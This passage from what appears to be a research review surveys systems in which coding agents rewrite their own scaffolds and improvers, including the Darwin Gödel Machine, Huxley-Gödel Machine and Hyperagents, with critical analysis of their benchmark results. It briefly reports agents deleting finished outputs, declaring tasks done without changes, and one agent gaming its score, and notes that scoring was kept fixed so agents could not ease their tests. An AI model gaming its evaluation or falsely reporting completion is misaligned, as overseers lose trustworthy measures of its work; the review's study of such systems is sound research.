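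They also conclude that written strategy is less useful than tools, middleware and memory. But the memory is also written text. It consists of 12 lessons about specific situations, while the new system prompt has 79 lines of general working rules. The results could therefore equally mean that specific advice is more useful than general advice.

One of their cases does show what code can add. The agent had to render an image and save it to a file. It produced the correct image, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up, as in the Meta-Harness log, even though the prompt already warned against destroying finished work. The proposer added a guard to the shell tool that blocks commands that would delete a finished output. The agent had failed both attempts before the change and passed both after it.

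### The same model as proposer

In *Self-Harness*, the model that performs the tasks also proposes the changes, so the method doesn't depend on a stronger model. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues give the proposer failures already sorted into groups, so it doesn't have to search through raw logs. Two failures go into the same group only if the grader rejected them for the same reason and the agent's behaviour was of the same type and contributed in the same way. Two runs that both time out can therefore go into different groups if one was stuck in a loop and the other was waiting for a download.

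The model then proposes several different small edits, each aimed at one group. Its input also includes the behaviours that led to success and the edits already tried. The acceptance gate requires the pass rate to rise on at least one of two task sets and fall on neither.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on parts of three benchmarks, starting from a minimal scaffold. The table gives the overall pass rate before and after, in per cent.

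| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 48.6 → 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 22.5 → 52.2 |
| GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 52.0 → 55.5 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

All nine combinations improved. Qwen3.5 was by far the weakest model at the start, yet its own proposals more than doubled its score on each of the three benchmarks. A model evidently doesn't have to be good at a set of tasks to suggest useful changes to its scaffold, at least when that scaffold is very simple.

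The largest gain, GLM-5's 40.6 points on AppWorld, came from two rules. One required the agent to read every page of a list before acting on it. The other required it to return an answer only when asked for information. Previously, it had been adding text answers to tasks that needed only an action. Some of the gain probably comes from knowing how tasks must end in AppWorld, which is useful there but not evidence of a more capable agent.

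The gate is also less strict than it sounds. If an edit has no effect, its measured score on each set is about as likely to rise as to fall. The chance that neither score falls, so that the edit passes, is therefore about one in four, or slightly more because scores can tie. Zhang and colleagues evaluated each candidate twice, which makes harmful edits easier to catch but doesn't reduce the chance that a useless one passes. Requiring a minimum improvement would reduce that chance.

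### A scaffold written as a prompt

The scaffold in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a text, not code, that the user adds to the task. It describes a team of agents, what each one does, what information they pass to each other and in what order they work. A model revises this text for one task at a time.

The RHI method also needs no numerical score. In each round, the agent attempts the task once and a second model judges whether the result is better than the previous one. The proposer then uses the history of these verdicts to write the next version of the scaffold. Each round needs one run and one comparison, whereas comparing every pair in a population of ten scaffolds would take 10 runs and 45 comparisons. The saving is smaller compared with a system like Meta-Harness, which scores each candidate instead of comparing pairs.

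The justification for comparing only neighbouring versions is a simple model of preference. Suppose each scaffold H has a fixed quality u(H) for the task, and the chance that the judge prefers H to H′ depends only on the difference:

$$\Pr(H \succ H') = \sigma\big(u(H) - u(H')\big)$$

where σ is an increasing function that equals one half at zero. Any version that would beat its predecessor more than half the time is then truly better, and a chain of such wins leads upwards. A single verdict is only weak evidence of that, however. The judge also weighs six criteria, including rigour, presentation and code quality, so it might prefer B to A and C to B, but A to C. No single quality score could describe such preferences.

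The tests used 30 machine-learning research tasks that a model wrote from job advertisements in finance, robotics and pharmacy. After two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort won 20 of 30 comparisons against the same model at maximum effort. Claude Opus 4.8, also after two rounds, beat all three of its higher settings, including one that launches subagents automatically. It cost 23% less than maximum effort and 60% less than the subagent setting.

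Those savings appear to cover only the final run. Because RHI adapts the scaffold to a single task, a user who needs one answer also has to pay for the earlier attempts and the judging. The savings are more relevant to someone who repeats nearly the same task. Sonnet's gains levelled off after two to four rounds and didn't consistently bring it up to Opus 4.7. The results depend on the preferences of language models, which are weaker evidence than test results.

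### What the searches invent

Shah and Kathrotia reviewed systems of this kind and found that they repeatedly arrive at the same few mechanisms:

- Checks before stopping. The scaffold intercepts the agent's attempt to finish and makes sure that the required file exists, that the code has changed and that the tests pass. In *Self-Harness*, MiniMax M2.5 gained a subagent that looks for empty patches.
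- Loop breakers. Code counts repeated errors or tool calls and tells the agent to try something else. MiniMax's version steps in after 50 tool messages, asks for a summary of the evidence and directs the agent to the smallest remaining step.
- Recovery from empty turns. A reasoning model sometimes uses up its token allowance before it requests a tool. The scaffold detects this, summarises the unfinished reasoning and prompts the model to continue.
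- Persistent shell state. Each command may start in a fresh shell, so a program installed in one step can seem to be missing in the next. The scaffold preserves the working directory and the list of places where the shell looks for programs.

In graphical and robotic tasks, the equivalent is checking that an action had its intended effect, for example by comparing screenshots to see whether a click changed anything.

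Some of these inventions contain less code than their names suggest. Shah and Kathrotia describe persistent shell state as middleware that saves and restores settings. In the *Self-Harness* run they cite, the edit GLM-5 kept is a written instruction telling the model to make changes to such settings permanent. Most of the other edits kept for Terminal-Bench are also instructions, which the scaffold inserts at a particular stage. Their benefit may come as much from when the model reads them as from any enforcement.

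When separate searches reach the same solutions, it suggests that the weaknesses they address are real, but not that models discovered the solutions unaided. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, a research agent first searched the web for published scaffold designs, and the queries suggested to it included loop detection and checks before completion. Even without such help, a model may have learned these techniques from its training data, since engineers have used them for years.

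This could also explain why gains depend so much on the starting point. *Self-Harness* started with almost nothing and often gained 10 points or more. Meta-Harness gained 1.7 points with Opus 4.6, but its initial scaffold already had a checklist for finishing.

The mechanisms can also waste steps. The Meta-Harness proposer found that some agents solved a task early and then spent 15 to 40 more steps confirming the solution, because each confirming command restarted the checklist. In Lin and colleagues' work, a similar check before stopping helped on easy tasks but used up turns on hard ones.

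### One scaffold, four edits

An experiment by Shah and Kathrotia is small enough to follow edit by edit. They started with a 142-line scaffold made up of four Python files, one for each component they distinguish: context, control, actions and verification. The executor was Gemini 3.8 Flash, limited to 12 turns per task, and the proposer was a stronger Gemini model. The tasks were 60 bug fixes from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. They used 12 for development and 8 for validation, all from the mathematics library SymPy. They held out the other 40, half from SymPy and half from the web framework Django.

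| Method | Held-out tasks solved, of 40 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 2 | 114,800 |
| Best of three attempts | 2 | 237,600 |
| Written rules only | 1 | 60,500 |
| Unrestricted rewrite | 17 | 451,600 |
| Gated edits, one file at a time | 16 | 46,700 |

The original scaffold failed in two main ways. In most runs, the agent used all 12 turns rereading large files that filled its context. In the rest, it declared the task finished without changing any code. Extra attempts didn't help, because the context filled up the same way each time.

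The proposer's file of written rules began by forbidding the agent to finish with an empty or untested change, but the agent often ignored this rule. On the Django tasks, the number of runs that ended without a verified change rose from three (15%) to six (30%). The rules also couldn't stop old output from filling the context, which was the more common problem. The drop from two solved tasks to one is too small to mean anything on its own, but the rules clearly didn't produce a gain like those from the code changes.

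The unrestricted rewrite changed all four files at once. It raised the turn limit to 28 and kept recent files and command output at full length. The rewritten scaffold solved 17 tasks at almost four times the original cost, and one run used more than 2.8 million tokens.

In the gated version, the proposer edited one file at a time. Each edit had to pass on the validation tasks, the new code had to run during testing, and the average cost had to stay below 110,000 tokens per task. The four edits were:

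1. Context, accepted. The scaffold shortens any output more than two turns old to its beginning and end. It also adds a line that tells the model how many turns remain and what it has edited. Accuracy on the development and validation tasks rose fivefold, and token use fell.
2. Actions, accepted. The agent now views files in sections, long command output is cut, and the finish command fails if no code has changed.
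3. Control, rejected. The proposer raised the turn limit from 12 to 18. The agent solved more development tasks but fewer validation tasks, and the cost went over the cap.
4. Verification, accepted. The agent can't finish until its patch contains a change, the edited files compile, and a test run after the last edit succeeds.

The rejected edit shows why a separate validation set matters, since it looked better on the development tasks alone. But with only eight validation tasks, each worth 12.5 points, the fall in validation score could easily be chance. The rewrite also did well with far more turns, which suggests that a higher turn limit isn't harmful in itself. The edit would have been rejected anyway because it exceeded the cost cap.

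The finished gated scaffold solved 16 tasks with about a tenth as many tokens as the rewrite. Shah and Kathrotia also gave both scaffolds, unchanged, to a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon. It solved 15 tasks with the gated scaffold, 12 with the rewrite and 4 with the original.

On 40 tasks, an improvement from 2 to 16 is much too large to be luck, but 16 and 17 are effectively the same, as are 15 and 12. The difference in tokens is clearer, though only the gated search had a cost limit. The gated search also used 100 runs of the agent, while the rewrite used 24 for a single revision with no chance to correct it. A fairer test would give the rewrite the same number of runs and the same cost limit as the gated search, and repeat both searches several times, because the same proposer could write a quite different scaffold on another run.

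## Can an agent improve the part of itself that does the improving?

The proposers in the previous section worked the same way throughout a search. Lee and colleagues wrote their proposer's standing instructions by hand, and found that improving them helped more than changing the number of rounds. A system that could rewrite those instructions and the code around them might therefore get better at finding improvements during a search. This is hard to measure, because an agent can score higher on the tasks without getting better at improving itself.

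### From proofs to tests

The ideal case is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that the rewrite can also change the part of the program that searches for proofs. In *Goedel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber showed that these rewrites are globally optimal, within the limits that Gödel's theorems set on provability. The proof has to show that switching now is better than continuing to search, so it already takes into account any better rewrite the machine might find later.

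Requiring proof that a change will help is too strict for an agent built on a language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool for running tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent that works in another, even though it sounds useful to any coding agent. Whether it helps depends on the model's training and on the task, and nobody can describe these precisely enough for a proof. Their system therefore makes the change and measures the result.

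EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, shows why the measurement matters. The program wrote and modified its own problem-solving rules, but according to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. The systems below mostly use a benchmark for this instead.

### Two early systems

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) starts with a short program called an improver, which uses a language model to write better versions of a given piece of code. Since the improver is also a piece of code, STOP can apply it to itself:

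$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

Here L is the language model and û is the meta-utility, which scores an improver by how much it improves solutions to other tasks. STOP therefore assumes that a program good at improving other code will also be good at improving itself. The model made useful changes less often when given only an English description of the scoring function instead of its source code.

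The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Robeyns and colleagues published in 2025, uses the same codebase to solve tasks and to improve itself. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the best version of SICA becomes the meta agent after each round of benchmark tests. One of its sub-agents then studies the archive and proposes a change, another writes the code, and a separate step verifies it.

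In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) ran SICA as a baseline for their system. SICA raised an agent's score from 40.0% to 50.0% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and from 20.3% to 25.4% on Polyglot. The SWE-bench run broke down after 360 of its 800 evaluations because the agent kept producing inputs too long for the model.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

SICA always builds on its best version, so it can get stuck if no single change improves that version. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps weaker versions as well, in case one of them leads to something better. Each round has four steps:

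1. The program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. A model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it attempted, including the benchmark's private tests, which the agent itself never sees. It proposes one general improvement, written like an issue on GitHub.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, as it would for any other repository.
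4. The new agent attempts the benchmark. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Testing every agent on a full benchmark would take too long, so weak agents get fewer tasks. Each new agent first attempts 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code attempt 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent attempts another 140 if it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive. Even so, a single run of 80 rounds on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

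The starting agent had only a command shell and a simple file editor. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, but the tasks used to measure this had also guided the search. Its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The Polyglot gain is better evidence of a general improvement because the search had used only 60 of the 225 tasks.

The best agents could view part of a file and replace a single passage, whereas the original agent had to handle whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them, so some of the gain probably came from extra computation. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and SICA's rule would not have selected either.

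Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the design by removing or replacing them one at a time. The table gives the best agent's score in per cent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

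The third row is the most direct evidence on whether the agent got better at improving itself. When the original agent wrote every change, the search still achieved about 60% of the full gain. Going by these results, better self-modification accounts for at most the remaining 40%, and the real share is uncertain. On Polyglot, that 40% is five tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a ten-point difference is unlikely to be luck, but Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated runs of the reduced versions.

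The later agents also broke their own code less often, which supports the same conclusion. About 51% of the agents that the full system produced on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent wrote every change.

DGM can't change the archive, the rule for picking parents or the prompt that produces proposals. (A later section describes how one of its agents gamed its score.)

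### Better ancestors and better evidence

DGM uses an agent's own score as a sign of how good its descendants will be. Wang and colleagues found that this is a weak guide. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between an agent's score and the best result among its descendants was 0.29 in DGM and 0.44 in SICA. Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. It adds up their results:

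$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks solved in the clade of } a}{\text{tasks attempted in the clade of } a}$$

CMP stands for clade metaproductivity, the score that the best agent in the clade is expected to reach by the end of the search. HGM estimates it from the share of tasks the whole clade has solved. Suppose agent X solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solved 20 of 60, while agent Y solved 8 of 20 and its descendants 40 of 60. X has the better score, but its clade has solved 40% of its tasks and Y's has solved 60%, so HGM is more likely to build on Y. After Wang and colleagues removed the most closely related scores from the estimate, its correlation with descendants' best results was 0.78 when agents with more test results were given more weight. Without the weighting, the correlation falls to 0.51, not much above SICA's 0.44.

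HGM also tests agents on one task at a time, so it can abandon a bad one early. It creates a new agent only when the number of evaluations, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, so 800 evaluations allow about 55 agents.

A theorem links HGM to the original Gödel machine by showing that a program that knew the true CMP of every agent could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that each rewrite uses one unit of the budget and that proofs use none. It gives a reason to measure clades, but it doesn't establish how close HGM's estimate of CMP is to the true value.

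With equal numbers of evaluations, HGM scored 56.7% on the SWE-bench tasks and 30.5% on Polyglot, while DGM scored 53.3% and 27.1%. Each difference is about two tasks, which could easily be chance. The differences in computing time are much larger. HGM used 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, while DGM used 1,231 and 2,385. Some of the saving comes from a program that keeps every processor busy, not from choosing better ancestors.

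*Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's search but changes what the agent sees before it edits itself. HGM and DGM normally show the agent one failed attempt, which may have failed by accident. MGM sometimes shows two attempts by the same agent at different tasks, which can reveal a recurring fault. At other times it shows attempts at the same task by agents from different lineages. If one agent succeeded, the other can look for what the successful agent did differently and adapt that to its own code.

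The argument for comparing failed tasks is that it narrows down which part of the scaffold could be at fault. Suppose a failed task depends on six parts, one of which is faulty. A random guess finds the fault one time in six. If a second task failed for the same reason and shares only three of those parts, the chance rises to one in three. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this and confirm it in simulations, but both the proof and the simulations assume that the agent can recognise which failures have a common cause.

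Their main experiment used the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and allowed each system 200 evaluations and 24 edits. The table gives accuracy in per cent on subsets of 60 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 68.3 | 50.8 |
| HGM | 73.3 | 77.9 |
| MGM | 78.3 | 93.2 |
| MGM without comparing tasks | not tested | 79.7 |
| MGM without comparing agents | not tested | 74.6 |

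The Polyglot gain is large, and the finished agent scored 93.3% on all 225 tasks, most of which the search hadn't used. The SWE-bench difference is only three tasks. The last two rows are hard to interpret because each kind of comparison on its own did about as well as HGM, which uses neither. The two may work much better together, or results may vary a lot between runs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how often they could repeat these experiments.

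People designed the better search in both HGM and MGM. The two systems show that the rules around a self-improving agent matter, but the agent can't change those rules.

### Hyperagents

DGM gets better at improving itself only because its task and its method of improvement are both coding. If its task were writing poetry, getting better at it wouldn't make DGM better at editing its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out to remove that dependence in *Hyperagents*. Jenny Zhang led both studies.

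A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. The meta agent can therefore change how it reads past results, what it keeps in memory and how it decides what to change next. The DGM-Hyperagents system keeps DGM's archive but drops the fixed prompt that DGM used to write proposals.

Both parts start out simple. The task agent calls a model once and returns the answer. The meta agent has a shell and a file editor, and is told to modify any part of the codebase. It is also told where to find earlier results and how many rounds are left.

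In the main experiment, each hyperagent learned two tasks in one run of 100 rounds. In paper review, GPT-4o reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a reward function that is used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to learn to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a reward for a different goal, raising the robot's body as high as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote all the changes to the program.

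Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times. The table gives median test scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
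| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing hand-built solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agent's judgement improved. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, not because GPT-4o couldn't judge papers. During one search, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so a correctly formatted guess would score about 0.5. The improvement in judgement is therefore closer to 20 points than to 71. The gain over the hand-built reviewer, an existing prompt from an automated research system, is 8 points on 100 test papers.

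In the robot task, the hand-built solution rewards height, which teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can. Hyperagents almost always found rewards that made it jump, while the customised DGM often found only rewards that made it stand.

On Polyglot, hyperagents raised their score on the full benchmark from 0.084 to 0.267 in separate runs of 80 rounds. DGM, which was designed for coding, had gone from 0.142 to 0.307. Hyperagents thus did about as well as DGM at coding, though they started and finished lower.

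### How much did the meta agent improve?

In paper review, the median run with an editable meta agent beat the hand-built reviewer, while the median run with a fixed meta agent never corrected the output format. The differences between the editable and fixed versions were statistically significant in both paper review and robot design.

However, the fixed meta agent is a weak baseline because its instruction doesn't mention what needs improving. One of the hyperagents' first useful changes was to tell the meta agent to study the results and look for weaknesses, which any engineer would have written at the start. Hyperagents also scored higher on both tasks than the customised DGM, which had such an instruction from the beginning, but neither difference was significant. The experiment therefore shows that a system can repair a poor meta agent, but not whether it can improve a good one.

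Five runs are also too few to settle that comparison. In the paired test that Zhang and colleagues used, a result from five runs can be significant only if all five favour the same method. The test could easily miss a real but moderate advantage.

The code shows that, without being asked, the meta agents built a log of scores across generations, a file of conclusions from earlier attempts, and a check for lopsided predictions. In one run, the meta agent noted that generation 55 reviewed papers accurately but too harshly, while generation 64 was better balanced but less accurate. Generation 66 then accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The meta agent blamed phrases such as "critical yet fair" for the leniency and replaced them with explicit grounds for rejection. In another note it concluded, "for LLMs, use structured processes, not attitude instructions".

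### Moving the meta agent to a new task

If the meta agent has learned something general, it should also help on a task it has never seen. To test this, Zhang and colleagues introduced a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent M starts from a task agent A and generates up to k new ones. M itself stays fixed, so that the measure reflects its ability at the start. Then

$$\text{imp@}k(M, A) = \max_{A' \in \mathcal{A}^{(k)}} \text{score}(A') - \text{score}(A)$$

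where $\mathcal{A}^{(k)}$ is the set of new task agents. In the experiments, validation scores determined which agent counted as the best, and the scores themselves came from separate test problems.

The new task was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, matching the marks experts gave. From each of the five earlier runs, Zhang and colleagues took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it most. They discounted gains in later generations, so a gain of 10 points counted as 6 in a child and 3.6 in a grandchild. They then ran 50 rounds with the whole hyperagent, with only one of its two parts, or with neither.

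| Transferred part | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The transfer test is the best evidence in the literature covered here that an agent improved the part of itself that does the improving. The transferred meta agents had never worked on grading, yet all five succeeded, and the worst of them nearly matched the best result from any other meta agent. The customised DGM's agents had a median of zero in the same kind of test, so what they had learned was specific to their old tasks.

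The starting agent again scored zero because of its output format, so an unknown part of the 0.63 comes from fixing the format. The transferred meta agents could produce a competent grader from almost nothing, but it did not beat ProofAutoGrader, a hand-written grader that scored 0.670 on the same test.

### Do the gains compound?

Recursive self-improvement would be most powerful if each gain made the next one easier. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens by letting hyperagents keep rewriting their meta agents for 200 rounds on the grading task. Those that started from a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference wasn't significant.

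The transferred hyperagents improved faster early on, but the others almost caught up. Prior experience therefore seems to have saved time without clearly raising the level the system could reach. The result also adds little to the 0.630 that a fixed meta agent reached in only 50 rounds in the earlier test. 200 rounds with an editable meta agent should have produced a larger gain if improvements to it were compounding strongly. Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that gains are harder to achieve at higher scores, but they also say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

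A system that starts from a good solution can still improve on it. When the search started with ProofAutoGrader as the first task agent and a transferred meta agent, it raised the test score from 0.670 to 0.700, and accuracy on the full set of grading problems rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new grader was better at recognising partly or almost correct solutions, which the original tended to mark as entirely right or wrong, but it recognised fewer of the fully correct ones.

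### What stayed outside the program

In the main experiments, hyperagents couldn't change the tasks, the scoring, the underlying model, the number of rounds or the rule for picking parents. That rule gives agent i a probability proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - \bar{\alpha})}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

where α is the agent's score, ᾱ the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n the number of its offspring that run. Suppose the archive holds three agents. One scores 0.5 and has four offspring, one scores 0.4 and has one, and one scores 0.3 and has none. Their chances are 22%, 38% and 40%. The weakest agent is the most likely choice because the system hasn't yet tried to build on it.

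In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues made this rule editable too. The average score on paper review and robot design was 0.428 with random selection throughout, 0.491 when hyperagents started from random selection and could rewrite it, and 0.532 with the hand-written rule. None of the differences was significant. In every run, the hyperagents soon replaced random selection with a version of a standard method that gives a bonus to rarely tried options. They then added further bonuses and adjustments, which seem to have made the rule less reliable.

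Comparing methods over the same number of rounds may also favour a hyperagent, because it can rewrite itself to call the model more often in each round, up to a time limit, and so use more computation. Zhang and colleagues leave a comparison using equal amounts of computation to future work.

They kept the scoring fixed for safety and comparability, and so that a hyperagent couldn't raise its score by making the test easier.

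## Can the loop run without an external score?

Most of the searches described so far keep a change when it raises a benchmark score. An agent in everyday use seldom has such a score. It may handle thousands of requests for which nobody has written tests or recorded the right answers, although it leaves a trace of every attempt.

An agent that optimises its own scaffold may lack one or more of three external checks: correct answers that show which attempts failed, a score for choosing between two versions of the scaffold, and a person who reviews changes before they take effect. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement by the absence of continuous human supervision but still allows outside verifiers, so a loop with no people in it can have a perfectly accurate external score. The systems below run without human review but differ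 in how much they rely on correct answers and scores.

### The generation–verification gap

Without an external score, a model has to rely on its own judgement. The generation–verification gap measures how much a model's outputs improve when the model selects among them. This is the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues calculated for models that judge their own answers. It is positive only if the model is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

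A similar calculation applies to scaffolds. Suppose a proposer writes N edits whose true effects on the pass rate are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model keeps the edit it rates highest, and its ratings have a correlation ρ with the true effects. The expected change is then

$$\mu + \rho\,\sigma\, m_N$$

where m is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 0.85 for three edits. If the average edit costs 1 point and σ is 5 points, a model with ρ = 0.4 gains about 0.7 points per round. A model with ρ = 0 loses a point per round. A loop therefore needs a positive gap unless its average edit already helps, in which case it can improve without choosing at all. Even then, the model has to recognise a weakness in existing code before it can write a helpful edit.

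*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual reason why checking an answer should be easier than producing one, which is that only producing it requires a search through many possibilities. Where no exact check exists, however, selecting answers by judgement raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee a correct result.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured the gap between recognising facts and recalling them. They fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell whether a statement of a fact was true before they could supply the fact, and the gap usually closed with more training. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Both models could neither recognise nor recall the most obscure facts, could recognise but not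 recall better-covered ones, and could do both for the best-covered. Models therefore have an advantage in checking a fact only at one stage of learning it.

Some apparent gaps between a model's ability to judge answers and its ability to produce them are illusory. Guessing scores about 50% on true-or-false questions and almost nothing on open ones, so Davidson and colleagues subtract the score that a constant answer would earn. The result also depends on which wrong answers are used, since "banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". An agent that judges its own work faces a harder test, because its wrong answers are ones it already treated as plausible. In their main experiments, Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers to be judged rather than having models judge their own. They also found that models trained on an updated fact often accepted both the old answer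 and the new one. A model that accepts nearly every answer, right or wrong, gains almost nothing by using its judgments to select among them.

Research on self-checking also gives reason to doubt that the loop can run without an external score. *VeriHarness* (2026) cites findings that models mostly confirm their own work when they check it. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) takes several verdicts from the same model and keeps only clear majorities, which reduces random errors but not errors that all the verdicts share.

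### Learning from the work of editing

SelfSearch makes no choice between versions, so it relies entirely on the average edit being useful. Yang, Kong and Jo (2026), in *SelfSearch*, use one agent program both to solve tasks and to edit itself. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent receives an editable copy of its own code and the records of the previous round's edits, including the reasoning, tool calls, results and code changes.
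2. It looks for a weakness that these records reveal, changes the copy and tests the change.
3. The edited copy becomes the agent that carries out the next round.

Two lines of agents run side by side and read each other's records. Agents in the "capability" line look for missing abilities, and those in the "adaptive" line look for better ways to change course when a plan fails. The starting agent makes two practice edits to provide the first records, and the system discards those edits. The result is the last agent in each line after ten rounds.

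The reasoning is that editing an agent is itself a coding job, so it should pose similar difficulties to other coding jobs. In one run, an agent shortened long search results by keeping the beginning and end of each line, which could hide matching text in the middle. In the next round, an agent in the other lineage read the record of this edit and centred each excerpt on the match.

In one search, GPT-5.6 Sol made the edits and GPT-5.6 Luna attempted the benchmark tasks. In the other, DeepSeek V4 Pro made the edits and V4 Flash attempted the tasks. The models attempting the tasks therefore didn't write their own improvements. The table gives success rates in per cent on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 60 from SWE-bench Multilingual (which covers languages other than Python) and all 89 from Terminal-Bench 2.1.

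| Model family and benchmark | Start | Capability | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Verified | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| GPT, Multilingual | 53.3 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT, Terminal-Bench | 43.8 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek, Verified | 81.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek, Multilingual | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek, Terminal-Bench | 65.2 | 73.0 | 71.9 |

Ten of the twelve comparisons show a gain, one a tie and one a loss. Most of the gains are small. The largest was ten tasks on Terminal-Bench, but the other line of the same search gained only one task there. Yang and colleagues ran one search per model family, so the variation between independent searches is unknown.

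Two comparison searches used scores on ten SWE-bench tasks to choose the final version. SelfSearch did about as well as both on other tasks, at a lower search cost ($4.03 for DeepSeek, versus $7.90 and $8.59). But ten tasks give a very coarse score, so the result doesn't show that SelfSearch can match a search with good feedback.

The evidence that the records themselves help is weak. Without them, the average on SWE-bench Verified fell from 76.2% to 74.2% for GPT and from 86.7% to 83.8% for DeepSeek, a difference of two to four tasks out of 120. Keeping the original agent as the editor had a similar effect. Many of the useful changes were also standard. The starting agent could only replace whole files, and both searches added tools to replace exact passages and view part of a file. The Darwin Gödel Machine had found similar tools with the help of benchmark scores.

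### Merging edits instead of ranking them

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. Their system, ELITE, compares code instead of using a score. In each of ten rounds, a model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness. The agent implements each improvement separately, starting from the same parent. It then reviews all the working versions, decides which changes are compatible, and writes one new agent that combines the best of them.

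One version reported whether a shell command had failed but timed out when the output was long. Another returned all the output but didn't report failures. The merged version returned 100,000 lines of output and the correct failure code. Choosing the higher-ranked version would have kept only one of these improvements.

ELITE used the same model to edit the agent and to attempt tasks. The comparison below used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro (a set of longer repair jobs) and 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. It shows the mean success rate (%) and standard deviation over three complete searches.

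| Method | Pro | Verified | Polyglot | Task attempts during search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – |
| DGM | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 63.3 ± 1.2 | 62.7 ± 1.2 | 810 |
| HGM | 88.3 ± 1.7 | 65.3 ± 3.1 | 64.7 ± 1.2 | 800 |
| ELITE | 85.6 ± 1.0 | 73.3 ± 1.2 | 69.3 ± 2.3 | 0 |

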